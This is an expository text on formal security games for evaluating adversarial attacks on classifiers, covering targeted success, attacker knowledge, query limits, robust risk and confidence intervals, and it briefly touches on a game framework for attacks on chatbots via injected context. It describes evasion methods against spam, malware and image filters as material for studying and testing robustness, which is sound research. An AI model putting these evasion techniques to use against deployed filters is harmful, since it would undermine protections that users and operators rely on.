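For a randomized classifier, "labels correctly" needs its own rule. If one correct answer is enough to enter X₀, the image from the last example enters 90% of the time and then scores 0.10 unaltered. This is better than 0.18 because it equals the classifier's real error on the image. A stricter rule could require 100 correct answers out of 100 calls. The same image would then pass with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 3 in 100,000, while an image that the classifier labels correctly 99.9% of the time would pass about 90% of the time. Running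 the game once with an attacker who alters nothing measures the baseline error that always remains.

Some classifiers can also refuse to label an input flagged as suspicious. A refusal differs from y, so the untargeted test as written would count every detected attack as a success. The definition then needs a further clause. For example, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines a game in which an attacker facing such a classifier must cause a wrong label without being detected.

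The repair can make a less accurate classifier look stronger. Suppose classifier A labels 95% of the test images correctly and an attacker can make it mislabel 20% of those, while classifier B labels only 60% correctly and an attacker can make it mislabel 15% of those. The repaired game, run over X₀, gives the attacker a success rate of 0.20 against A and 0.15 against B, so B looks stronger. Yet under attack A still labels 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of all images correctly, and B only 0.60 × 0.85 = 51%. Anyone who uses X₀ should therefore report ordinary accuracy alongside the attacker's success rate.

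One could instead keep every image and count the mislabelled ones as failures. Over the whole test set, A then fails on 24% and B on 49%. Diochnos and colleagues define risk this way, so their error-region risk at a budget of zero is the ordinary error rate. They also describe a stricter variant by Suggala and colleagues, which requires the label to be wrong for both x and x′ and then subtracts the original risk. Whether an unaltered, mislabelled image is a trivial win therefore depends on what the failure rate should measure. It certainly is one if the attacker chooses a small N and selects only such images.

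### If the attacker picks the target

In EV-CSA the attacker names the target label with each submission, so if the classifier is deterministic, producing that particular wrong label is no harder than producing any wrong label.

The best attacker gets the same score in the targeted game and the repaired untargeted game, provided it can find out the classifier's labels. Suppose an altered image x′ succeeds in the untargeted game, so its label is some z ≠ y. The attacker finds out z by sending x′ to Classify or running the code, then submits x′ to the targeted game with t = z. The classifier returns the same label, so x′ succeeds there too. Conversely, every targeted success has C(x′) = t with t ≠ y, so it is also an untargeted success. An attacker without Classify or the code would have to guess z.

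Against a randomized classifier, an attacker who aims at one wrong label may succeed less often than one who accepts any wrong label, because the label may change between the query and the scoring. Suppose there are k labels and the classifier mislabels a given x′ with probability u. That probability is spread over k − 1 wrong labels, so the most likely of them has a probability of at least the average, u/(k − 1). An attacker who aims at that label therefore succeeds with probability between u/(k − 1) and u.

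For a digit with k = 10 and u = 0.6, the guarantee is 0.6/9, or about 0.07. The actual success rate will usually be higher, since wrong answers tend to cluster. If the classifier answers "9" with probability 0.35, "7" with 0.15 and "1" with 0.10, the attacker chooses "9" and succeeds 35% of the time. The attacker has to learn these probabilities first, for instance by sending x′ to Classify a few hundred times. The guarantee is very weak when there are many labels. For ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, u = 0.6 guarantees only 0.6/999, or about 0.0006.

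With two labels, k − 1 = 1, and the targeted and untargeted forms are the same even for a randomized classifier. Most spam and malware filters have two labels, and for them the direction of the error matters. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual attack as altering a malicious sample until the classifier labels it legitimate, for example by writing "che@p" for "cheap" in a spam email. If X contained both kinds of email, an untargeted game would also count it as a win when the spammer got a legitimate email blocked. To exclude that, X should contain only spam.

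### If someone else picks the target

The targeted game is a harder test when the attacker cannot choose the target t. Experimenters can draw t at random from the wrong labels or set it by a fixed rule. Sharad and colleagues follow earlier work and run each targeted attack with two rules. "Next" takes the class after the correct one, as in the earlier example of a "9" that should become a "0". "Least likely" takes the class with the lowest predicted probability for the image.

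The choice can matter more than the classifier does. Take a deterministic digit classifier and four images, and suppose the attacker can reach only these wrong labels within the budget:

| Correct label | Wrong labels within reach | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5, 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 3, 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 8 | 6 |

If the attacker picks the targets, it succeeds on three of the four images, or 75%, the same as in an untargeted attack. If the targets are random, its chances on the four images are 2/9, 1/9, 2/9 and 0, which average 5/36, or about 14%. With "next" targets it succeeds only on the "8", or 25%, and with "least likely" targets it never succeeds. The classifier and attacker are the same in all four cases, so a "targeted success rate" is ambiguous unless the paper also states how the targets were chosen.

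When the target label is drawn at random, an attacker can ignore it and submit its best untargeted image. If that image is misclassified with probability u, the classifier outputs the target label with probability u/(k − 1), because each of the k − 1 wrong labels is equally likely to be the target. This gives a floor for targeted success, which is 10% with 10 classes and u = 0.9. A good attacker designs x′ for the target it receives and should do better.

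"Next" depends on how the classes are numbered. For digits, the class after "8" looks fairly similar to it, while the class after "4" does not. Renumbering the labels would change the score without changing the classifier. However, the "next" target for each image is the same for every classifier tested. The "least likely" target may differ between classifiers on the same image, since each ranks the labels in its own way. It is probably the most demanding of the three in most cases, although a label that ranks low at x may still be the classifier's output at a nearby point. A defence that holds only against least-likely targets may still be weak against an attacker who accepts any error.

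To fix the target, the game assigns a target T(x) to every x in X₀ before the run, and Attack looks it up instead of accepting t from the attacker. If N is small, the attacker can still choose which images to attack. In the example above, the attacker would look for more 8s, since their next class is within reach. Setting N to the size of X₀ prevents this.

### The older meaning of "targeted"

Before work on neural networks made attacks on output labels common, "targeted" referred to which inputs the attacker cared about. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) classifies attacks partly by specificity. In a targeted attack, the attacker cares about one input or a small set of inputs. An indiscriminate attack has a broader goal, which might be "any false negative", meaning any harmful input that gets through. Huang and colleagues regard specificity as a continuous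 scale. Zhang and colleagues repeat the distinction, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that poisoning attacks aimed at a chosen input are also called "targeted".

Huang and colleagues give the example of SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the emails it receives. In their indiscriminate attack, the attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter, once retrained, blocks legitimate email of every kind. In their targeted attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular legitimate email and fills the spam with words that this email is likely to contain. Both are poisoning attacks, and the wrong label is "spam" in both, so the newer sense of "targeted" does not distinguish them.

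An attack can be targeted in both senses. A burglar at a face-recognition gate has to use their own face, which makes the attack targeted in the older sense. If the gate opens only for the director, the attack is also targeted in the newer sense. EV-CSA lets the attacker choose the starting samples, so even the targeted form of EV-CSA is fairly indiscriminate in the older sense. To model the burglar, one would set N = 1 and let X contain only photographs of the burglar.

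### A game with separate rules for correct behaviour and trivial wins

The repairs so far mix the question of whether the classifier behaved badly with the question of whether the attack was trivial. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, by Villa, Kohno and colleagues, defines a separate predicate, or true-or-false test, for each. The predicate φ, which defines acceptable behaviour, takes a prompt, its context (such as a system's standing instructions) and the result, and is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. ψ takes the record of the whole run and is true if the attack was trivial. The attacker wins if both predicates are false.

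A set of flags called ATK lists the attacker's powers. The flag "see_model" lets the attacker see the trained model, and "black_box" lets it query the model without seeing inside. The flag "inject_learn" lets it alter the training data, and "inject_infer" lets it choose the context that accompanies its prompt. The game trains the model over several rounds, applying the powers the flags allow. The attacker then outputs a prompt and a context, the model answers once, and the game checks φ and ψ.

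The framework covers classifiers as well as chatbots and agents, so EV-CSA should fit. For a single submission it could look like this:

```
Game Evade(ATK)
 1  train C on data the attacker has not touched
 2  view ← code of C if see_model is in ATK, otherwise empty
 3  run the attacker on (view, X, ε),
    with access to Classify if black_box is in ATK
 4  the attacker outputs (x, x′, t)
 5  z ← C(x′), with fresh random values
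 6  if φ is true: output 0
 7  if ψ is true: output 0
 8  output 1
```

For an untargeted attack, φ is true if z = y, and for a targeted attack it is true if z ≠ t. In both cases, ψ is true if x is not in X₀ or if d(x, x′) > ε. In the targeted case, ψ is also true if t = y. "Inject_learn" is off because evasion does not change training, and "inject_infer" has no effect on an image classifier that has no context. To score N submissions, the game repeats lines 4 to 7, and ψ also takes the earlier submissions as input so that it can reject a starting sample the attacker has already used.

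Written this way, the targeted condition looks a little odd because it counts every label except t as acceptable behaviour. If the attacker wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign and the classifier labels it a tree, φ is satisfied. This is reasonable if only the speed limit label would help the attacker, but the car's owner would still consider the classification wrong.

The rewritten game departs from the framework of Villa and colleagues on one point. Their ψ is always false if the attacker leaves the training data unchanged, because they see no trivial attacks in that case. This makes sense for a chatbot, since any harmful answer to any prompt is a real failure, but for evasion it brings back the trivial wins that the repairs removed. They define the attacker's advantage as its probability of winning minus (1 − p), where p is a lower bound on the probability that the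 model behaves correctly when an efficient algorithm without access to the model chooses the input. Suppose p = 0.95 for some deterministic classifier. An attacker with access to Classify tries natural images until it finds one that the classifier gets wrong, which takes about 20 queries at an error rate of 5%. It submits that image unaltered and wins with certainty, so its advantage is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Without a ψ that checks starting samples and distances, practically every useful classifier would be insecure.

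The advantage is the attacker's win rate minus the baseline 1 − p, so it measures how much the attacker gains from access to the model and can hide how often the classifier fails. The algorithm that chooses the input for the baseline doesn't see the model, but it may use the same sources of data, so it can train a similar classifier and prepare adversarial samples on that. If 60% of these samples also fool the real classifier, p can be at most 0.40. An attacker with the full code who wins 95% of the time then has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Against a classifier with p = 0.95, an attacker who wins 40% of the time has the same advantage, 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

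Unlike the flags, EV-CSA can also represent an attacker who sees only part of the model. "See_model" reveals either the whole model or nothing, and Villa and colleagues state that their games do not cover an attacker with a restricted view of its internals. In EV-CSA, one can give the attacker the neural network's code but not the code of the defence around it.

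## Stating what the attacker knows and may ask

Sharad and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker in EV-CSA by how much of the classifier's code each receives. A black-box attacker gets only public information. A white-box attacker gets everything, including the network's weights (the numbers learned in training) and any defence around the network. A gray-box attacker gets part of the code, typically the network without the defence.

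Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 10 before passing the image to the network. One pixel of an image originally has the value 100, and the network mislabels the image once that pixel reaches 103. An attacker who knows only the network raises the pixel to 104, the defence rounds it back to 100, and the attack fails. An attacker with the full code raises it to 106, which the defence rounds up to 110, and the attack succeeds.

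Many well-known attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, are designed for an attacker who has the whole network. Sharad and colleagues class these attacks as gray-box when the attacker prepares samples on the undefended network and then submits them to a defended one. The attacker prepares these samples without calling Classify, although the game allows a gray-box attacker to call it. The success rate of such samples is therefore only a lower bound on what a gray-box attacker can achieve.

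Sharad and colleagues also call the black-box attacker "non-adaptive" and the white-box attacker "fully adaptive". By "adaptive" they mean that the attacker has tailored its method to the defence. In the signature game, an adaptive attacker is one who chooses each query based on earlier replies, so a black-box attacker with access to Classify can also be adaptive in that sense.

### What Classify is worth to each attacker

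A white-box attacker gains nothing from calling Classify because it can run the code itself. This also holds for a randomized classifier, because the attacker's runs use different random values but produce each label with the same probability as Classify does. The exception is a classifier that keeps a secret value from one call to the next.

The gray-box attacker in the rounding example can query Classify instead of reading the missing code. The attacker sends the image with the pixel at 104 and gets the correct label, then tries 106 and gets a wrong one. These two queries are enough to find a misclassified image without knowing what the defence does.

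A black-box attacker can use Classify to search directly for an adversarial sample or to label images for training a substitute network. In the second case, called a transfer attack, the attacker crafts samples that fool the substitute and tries them on the real classifier.

### Why the number of queries should be a parameter

With c as a query counter that starts at 0 and Q as the limit, the missing cap on Classify looks like this:

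```
Oracle Classify(x)
    if c = Q: return nothing
    c ← c + 1
    y ← C(x), with fresh random values
    return y
```

How much a limit of Q queries restricts the attacker depends on what each query returns. Some services return scores, such as 0.62 for "3" and 0.31 for "8". If a small change to the input lowers the first score to 0.60, the attacker knows it is making progress. If the service returns only the label, the attacker sees "3" both times and can't tell that the change helped.

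Label-only attacks therefore look for the boundary where the label changes. The attacker picks a direction, which is a pattern of pixels to brighten and pixels to darken, and finds how strongly to apply it before the label becomes wrong. If the label is right at strength 0 and wrong at strength 256, trying 128 and then halving the remaining interval each time finds a boundary to within one level in 8 queries. The attacker can then compare a slightly different direction with one more query, by applying it at the same strength. If the label is already wrong there, the new direction reaches an error sooner. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this one-query comparison in an attack meant to need fewer steps, and describes the number of queries that label-only attacks require as a major obstacle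 to using them in practice.

The number of queries needed has fallen a lot. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that one established method typically tries 200 directions for a single update. Their attack is designed to work with fewer than 100 queries in total, and it computes its first direction from the image without using queries. On ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the label changed at an average distance of 0.078 along that direction on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 levels out of 255. Along the starting direction of ADBA, the strongest earlier attack of this type, the distance was 0.354, or about 90 levels. With a cap of 50 queries per image, Liu and colleagues report a success rate 32.5% above ADBA's, with about two-thirds as many queries on average.

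A limit of 1,000 queries would allow the older method only five updates, but it would hardly constrain the newer attack. However, the version of the newer attack that adjusts its own settings uses about 15 queries per image to do so, or 25 if the network has been hardened, and its success rate drops when the limit is below 20. Which attack looks best can therefore depend on the query limit Q.

The attack's success rate also depends on whether Q applies to each image or to the whole run. Suppose an attack needs 20, 30, 40, 70 and 400 queries for five images. With 50 queries per image, it succeeds on three of the five. With 250 queries in total, the attacker can first use up to 50 on each image, which takes 190, and then divide the remaining 60 between the two unsolved images. The fourth image needs only 20 more, so the attack succeeds on four of the five.

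The average number of queries per success can also mislead. In this example, it rises from 30 to 40 when the cap is raised from 50 queries per image to 100, because the higher cap lets the attack succeed on a harder image. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why their attack's average on ImageNet sometimes exceeds that of a weaker attack.

Some deployed systems impose their own query limits. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) describe an attacker who emails infected PDF files to their own account to see which ones the provider's filter accepts. The attacker expects the provider to block them after a certain number of attempts. The researchers suggest measuring the attacker's effort as a weighted sum, for example N_d + 0.5N_t + 0.01N_m, where N_d counts queries to the filter, N_t counts tests of whether a file is still malicious, and N_m counts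 random alterations. With 100 filter queries, 100 tests and 1,000 alterations, the total is 100 + 50 + 10 = 160. Against one detector with a stricter threshold and a cap of 2,500 filter queries, their attack evaded detection with 62% of files, compared with 8% for random search.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects caps on attack iterations, which the attacker runs on its own hardware, where the defender can't stop them. A cap on queries is different because queries go through the defender's service, but to enforce it the defender has to tell which queries come from the same attacker. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence that keeps a record of past queries, detected none of their attacks.

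### Knowledge as a set of oracles

"Black-box" doesn't distinguish an attacker who sees scores from one who sees labels, or an attacker with the training data from one without. Fenaux and Kerschbaum replace the three terms with a list of "information extraction oracles". Each oracle provides one piece of knowledge:

| Category | What an oracle can provide |
|---|---|
| Model | the parameters (weights); the exact architecture, or a list of possible ones; scores or labels for inputs the attacker sends |
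| Data | the training data; other data from the same distribution; unrelated data |
| Training | the complete training procedure, or a fact about it, such as the loss function |
| Defence | the algorithm and its settings; the algorithm with a list of possible settings; a list of possible defences |

The loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A gray-box attacker who knows the network but not the defence can query the parameters oracle but not a defence oracle.

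Fenaux and Kerschbaum then define an oracle O₁ as dominating another oracle O₂, written O₂ ⊏ O₁, if an efficient procedure can always work out O₂'s answer from O₁'s. An exact value dominates a list of possibilities that contains it, and a shorter list dominates a longer one that includes it. When an oracle returns several items, each item from the weaker oracle must follow from some item of the stronger one.

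An attacker who sees the scores can work out the label, because the label is the class with the highest score, but the label doesn't determine the scores. For example, two networks might give identical scores everywhere except on one image, where the first gives "3" a score of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.6. Both label the image "3", so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell the networks apart or work out the score. An attacker who has the parameters also knows the architecture and can run the network to get the scores. The scores don't determine the parameters, because infinitely many sets of weights may fit any finite number of scores, although an attacker can use the scores to build an approximate copy of the network.

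Neither labels nor the architecture dominates the other. An attacker with both has a combined oracle that returns both. Query limits can also make two oracles incomparable. The proof that scores dominate labels assumes the same limit for both. If one attacker can ask for 10 scores and another for 10,000 labels, the first can't work out an eleventh label and the second can't work out any score.

The ordering applies to the best possible attacker, who can always ignore extra information, and does not rank particular attacks. Dang and colleagues' attack received only accept or reject decisions from the detector, yet it outperformed an earlier attack that used the detector's scores. They attribute this to their attack also using the tests of whether a file was still malicious, and argue that a detector's scores can't reliably measure malice if the detector can be evaded.

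### A distinguisher instead of a distance

EV-CSA rejects any sample outside the distortion budget. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use a more general test, a distinguisher D, which outputs 1 to flag an input as adversarial and 0 to let it through. D may represent a human reviewer or an automatic check, and a budget is the special case in which D flags x′ if d(x, x′) > ε. With D, the game can cover attacks such as the cropped phishing pages described earlier, for which pixel distance makes little sense.

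A set of adversarial samples is indistinguishable from natural ones if D flags both equally often:

ζ = |Pr[D flags an adversarial sample] − Pr[D flags a natural sample]| = 0

If D flags 5% of adversarial samples and 3% of natural ones, ζ is 0.02. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider requiring ζ = 0 too strict in practice and call samples "stealthy" if ζ shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/n, where n is the total number of samples in the two sets. For n = 10,000 and the natural logarithm, that is about 0.0009 times an unspecified constant, so no single experiment can settle whether the samples are stealthy. The definition also depends entirely on D, so if D never flags anything, ζ is 0 even for pure noise.

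In condensed form, the game runs as follows:

```
 1  the defender trains C
 2  the attacker receives its oracles and D′, its own version of D
 3  the attacker generates samples x′ until D′ passes one
    or the generator repeats itself
 4  if D′ flags x′: output 0
 5  the attacker sends x′ to the defender
 6  if D flags x′: output 0
 7  r ← C(x′), with any defence in place
 8  untargeted: output 1 if r ≠ y, otherwise 0
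    targeted:   output 1 if r = t, otherwise 0
```

The defender moves first, so it can't retrain after receiving x′. The attacker uses D′ to check its sample in advance. D′ is normally the same as D, but it can represent the attacker's mistaken belief about D. If the attacker thinks the budget is 8 when it is 6, its sample may pass the attacker's own check at line 4 and fail at line 6. Line 8 contains the game's two evaluation functions.

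The published pseudocode needs two small corrections. Its loop for line 3 adds each sample to a list and then continues only if the sample is not on the list, so it always stops after one attempt. Checking the list before adding the sample would fix this. The defender's D also receives only x′, which is not enough for a distance check. The 2018 version of Attack has the same problem.

### Projected gradient descent as an example

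Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply the game to projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack by Madry and colleagues. PGD uses the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it would increase or decrease the loss. The attack repeats one step:

x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_old))

It moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the budget's limit.

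Take the four-pixel image (100, 150, 200, 50) with a budget of 8 under L∞ and α = 3. Suppose a toy classifier computes s = 2p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − 3p₄ from the four pixels and answers "3" if s is at least 60, and "8" otherwise. The correct label is "3", so the loss rises as s falls. The attack darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two:

| Step | Image | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 150, 200, 50) | 100 | 3 |
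| 1 | (97, 153, 197, 53) | 79 | 3 |
| 2 | (94, 156, 194, 56) | 58 | 8 |
| 3 | (92, 158, 192, 58) | 44 | 8 |

Step 3 would have moved each pixel 9 levels from its original value, so the projection reduced the change to 8. For this toy classifier, a single step of 8 would have given the same final image. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack recomputes it after each step.

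To run PGD, the attacker needs the parameters, the loss function, and a starting sample with its correct label. The attack is untargeted, and D is an L∞ limit of 0.3 for MNIST's handwritten digits, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and of 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10. The defence, adversarial training, trains the network on adversarial samples. It adds no step when the classifier is in use, so line 7 only runs the network.

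Recording the attacker's knowledge is error-prone, even in this example. In their table, Fenaux and Kerschbaum list the first PGD attacker as having no information about the defence, but in their text they give it full knowledge. The discrepancy probably makes little practical difference, because adversarial training changes the weights, which the attacker already has.

The table also covers three attackers whom Madry and colleagues called "black-box". Each has the training data and the original training procedure. Two also have the exact architecture, and the third has a list of possible architectures. All three know far more than the public information that defines a black-box attacker in EV-CSA.

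### What their survey found

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mostly from 2022 and 2023, and kept 20 for their quality and relevance. None of the 83 used any information about a defence. They then compared success rates that the papers themselves had reported. For undefended ImageNet classifiers, the results include:

| What the attacker has | Attack | Distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
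| Labels | MASSA | L2 | 99.49% |
| Scores | Pixle | L0 | 98.5% |
| Parameters and training data | BIA | L∞ | 97.82% |
| Possible architectures, training data and training procedure | BIA | L∞, 10/256 | 93.48% |
| The same | ATA | L0, 1,024 pixels | 79.65% |
| The same | LGV | L∞, budget not stated | 72.4% |

The last three are transfer attacks. The label-only attack has a higher success rate than an attack with access to the parameters, but this doesn't contradict the ordering, because the attacks used different distances, budgets and networks. The comparison also omits the number of queries behind the 99.49%. The figures do support the conclusion that undefended networks of that period were vulnerable to attackers with very different kinds of knowledge.

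Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than people had thought if the attacker has the training data and procedure. They add that papers often assume access to the training procedure without saying so. On CIFAR-10, a transfer attack with the training data reached 92.62% against undefended networks, while one with only unrelated data reached 47.19%. The second result comes from a different attack on a custom network, so the data may explain only part of the gap. Against defended CIFAR-10 networks, the survey gives the first attack an average of 47.52%, but the five rates listed (52.2, 49.9, 41.4, 47.5 and 21.6) average 42.52%. The recalculated average is close to the 42.13% and 41.70% that two attacks with access to the parameters achieved on other defended networks.

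A raw success rate also counts images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Fenaux and Kerschbaum correct for this with a relative score, the square of the success rate minus the square of the error rate on unaltered images. For the best ImageNet transfer attack, the average error rate on unaltered images was 25.14%:

0.9348² − 0.2514² ≈ 0.874 − 0.063 = 0.811

Suppose two attacks both succeed 80% of the time, one on a classifier that already misclassifies 60% of natural images and the other on one that misclassifies 10%. Their relative scores are 0.28 and 0.63, so the same success rate gives a lower score on a less accurate classifier. An attack that causes fewer errors than unaltered images do gets a negative score.

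Squaring the rates also has a drawback. The score equals the difference between the two rates multiplied by their sum, so the same increase counts for more when the classifier was worse to begin with. Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% scores 0.08, while raising it from 60% to 80% scores 0.28. A simple difference would give 0.20 in both cases. The repaired success conditions described earlier avoid this problem by starting only from correctly labelled images. At most 25.14 percentage points of the transfer attack's 93.48% can come from images that were already mislabelled, so the attack succeeds on at least 68.34/74.86, or about 91%, of the correctly labelled images.

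Fenaux's University of Waterloo thesis, *Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, sets out the same framework. Suri and Suya's *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* separately surveys more than 164 attacks and also finds that papers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Newer attacks still mix kinds of knowledge. One version of Xu and colleagues' label-only attack also uses gradients from substitute networks, so "label-only" describes what its queries return but not everything the attacker has.

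### A checklist for the attacker's knowledge

A complete description should say "none" where the attacker has nothing, since a blank could also be an oversight. The example describes an invented attack on a commercial image filter:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the network the attacker has | none, only a list of five likely architectures |
| What it knows about the defence | that the filter reduces noise, but not the settings |
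| What each query returns | a label, no scores |
| How many queries it may make, and whether the limit is per image or in total | 50 per image, including any used to adjust the attack |
| What data it has | 10,000 public photographs, none from the training set |
| What it knows about training | the loss function, but not the full procedure |
| Who picks the starting samples | the experimenter, who draws 200 at random |
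| Which test a sample must pass, and whether the attacker knows it | L∞ of at most 8 levels out of 255, known to the attacker |
| What it learns after submitting a sample for scoring | nothing |

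## Turning success rates into a statement of robustness

One run of EV-CSA gives a success rate for one attacker against one classifier. To claim that a defence works, one has to compare two such rates. In 2018, Sharad and colleagues did this with a factor ρ between 0 and 1. A defence is ρ-effective against an attack if

success rate with the defence ≤ ρ × success rate without it

Suppose an attack succeeds with 90% of its samples against an undefended classifier and with 18% once the defence is in place. The defence is then 0.2-effective against that attack, because 0.18 = 0.2 × 0.90. A defence that reduces another attack's success rate from 10% to 2% is also 0.2-effective, so ρ is hard to interpret without the two success rates.

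In later versions, Sharad and colleagues dropped ρ. They call the defended classifier "more robust" than the original if the attack's success rate is much lower at the same budget, or if the attacker needs a much larger budget for the same success rate. Including the budget improves the definition because some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. With no limit on the change, these attacks may succeed on nearly every image, defended or not, so the defence affects only the size of the change. The 2018 game had no budget, so its definition couldn't account for this difference.

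If a defender claims ρ = 0.5 and the attack's success rates are 0.80 without the defence and 0.50 with it, the claim is false, because 0.50 is more than 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If the defender claims only that success is "much lower", we can't tell from the same rates whether the claim is true, because nobody has said how much lower the rate must be. Values of ρ can also be multiplied, unlike claims of "much lower". If adding noise halves an attack's success rate, and a rounding step then cuts what remains to 0.4 of its value, the two together are 0.2-effective.

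The "or" in the later definition also allows a contradiction. Take two classifiers and one attack:

| Budget (brightness levels) | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% |
| 16 | 95% | 50% |

At a budget of 4, the attack succeeds much less often against A. But to succeed half the time, it needs a budget of only 5 against A and 16 against B. A is therefore more robust by the first measure, and B by the second. If A is the original classifier and B the defended version, adding the defence and removing it can both count as improvements, depending on the measure. Stating ρ at a fixed budget avoids this ambiguity, as does publishing the whole table.

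Neither definition includes accuracy. A digit classifier that always answers "8" is wrong about nine times in ten, but its prediction never changes, so the success rate of every untargeted attack in EV-CSA falls to zero and the classifier counts as a 0-effective defence. For a randomized classifier, one must either compare expected success rates in the inequality or measure how often the attacker reaches some fixed rate.

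### One attack or every attack

Both definitions are about a single named attack, and that limits them far more than the wording does. Suppose there are two attacks, P and Q, and a defence that was designed with P in mind:

| | P | Q | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| With the defence | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ratio | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The defence is 0.1-effective against P. An attacker who is free to choose switches to Q and still succeeds 60% of the time.

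For this sort of reason, published defences have often looked better than they were. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, describes a study in which Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. It was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

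A measured success rate shows that some attacker can do at least that well, but it puts no ceiling on the others. For a ceiling, one has to show that the classifier gives the right label to every input within the budget. Learning theorists build this requirement into their definition of error. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, defines the robust risk of a classifier, which other authors call adversarial risk. For a distortion budget it is

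R(C) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ sup over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1[C(x′) ≠ y] ]

The expression 1[C(x′) ≠ y] is 1 if the classifier mislabels x′ and 0 if it doesn't. The sup is the largest value of this expression over all allowed x′, so it is 1 if the classifier mislabels any of them. E is the average over natural inputs x and their labels y. Strictly speaking, robust accuracy is 1 − R(C). The formula doesn't include an attack because taking the sup is equivalent to using the best possible attacker.

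On a given test set, the best attacker's success rate in the game equals the robust risk if all of these conditions hold:

- The attacker has to submit one sample for every test image, so N is the size of X.
- The game and the risk use the same distance and budget.
- Success means C(x′) ≠ y, and an image that the classifier already mislabels counts as a success.
- The classifier is deterministic.
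- The attacker finds a misclassified x′ whenever one exists.

Real attacks don't reliably meet the last condition, so the "robust accuracy" in a results table is normally an upper bound on the true figure.

The definition of success can change the result. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and the best attacker can fool it on 36 of those 90. Of the 10 images it mislabels, 7 can be altered to change the predicted label. The robust risk is (36 + 10)/100 = 0.46, so robust accuracy is 54%. The untargeted rule in the published pseudocode, which counts any change of prediction, gives (36 + 7)/100 = 0.43. The repaired game, which starts only from correctly labelled images, gives 36/90 = 0.40.

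With a randomized classifier, it matters whether the attacker picks x′ before or after the random draw. For example, a classifier might toss a coin at each call to choose between two networks, where one alteration of an image fools only the first network and another fools only the second. An attacker who must choose before the toss succeeds half the time. If the "sup" is taken after the toss, it is always 1. EV-CSA draws the random values after the attacker submits x′, so the matching version of risk uses the highest probability of error that any single x′ can achieve, which is 0.5 here.

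The test images must also be ones the classifier wasn't trained on. Montasser proves that choosing the classifier in some fixed family with the lowest robust risk on the training data can fail badly on new data, even where a different kind of learning algorithm would succeed.

### The effect of N

A small N lets the attacker submit only the images on which it can fool the classifier, as in the earlier example with 10,000 images. If a deterministic classifier is vulnerable on 30 of 100 test images, the best attacker scores 0.30 at N = 100 and 1.00 at N = 30. In general, with K vulnerable images it scores K/N, or 1 if N is at most K.

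This also makes ρ depend on N. Suppose a defence reduces the number of vulnerable images from 60 to 30:

| N | Best score without the defence | Best score with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The defence halves the number of vulnerable images, yet at N = 30 it achieves nothing.

Sharad and colleagues allow any N from 1 to the size of X, so that the game can represent different security goals. At N = 100 in this example, the output is an error rate, which suits someone who wants to know how the classifier would perform if every image were attacked. At N = 1, the best attacker scores 1 unless the classifier withstands attack on every image. This standard is very harsh, but it is reasonable for a system that an attacker needs to fool only once.

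All of this assumes that the attacker chooses the images. If the experimenter draws them at random, the expected score in the example is 0.30 at any N, and a larger N only makes the measurement more precise.

### How precise is a rate from 100 samples?

Sharad and colleagues used 100 adversarial samples per attack. Suppose 30 of 100 succeed, and the starting samples were a random draw from the images one cares about. The standard error of the rate is

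√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.046

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated rate, which gives 0.30 ± 0.09, or 21% to 39%. If many people repeated the experiment with new images, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

Differences between two rates are even less certain. If the attack succeeds 30 times out of 100 without a defence and 20 times out of 100 with it, the defence looks 0.67-effective. But if the two tests used separate sets of images, the difference is 0.10 ± 0.12, so the data are compatible with a defence that does nothing. Using the same images in both tests usually narrows the interval, because neither test can then have an easier set.

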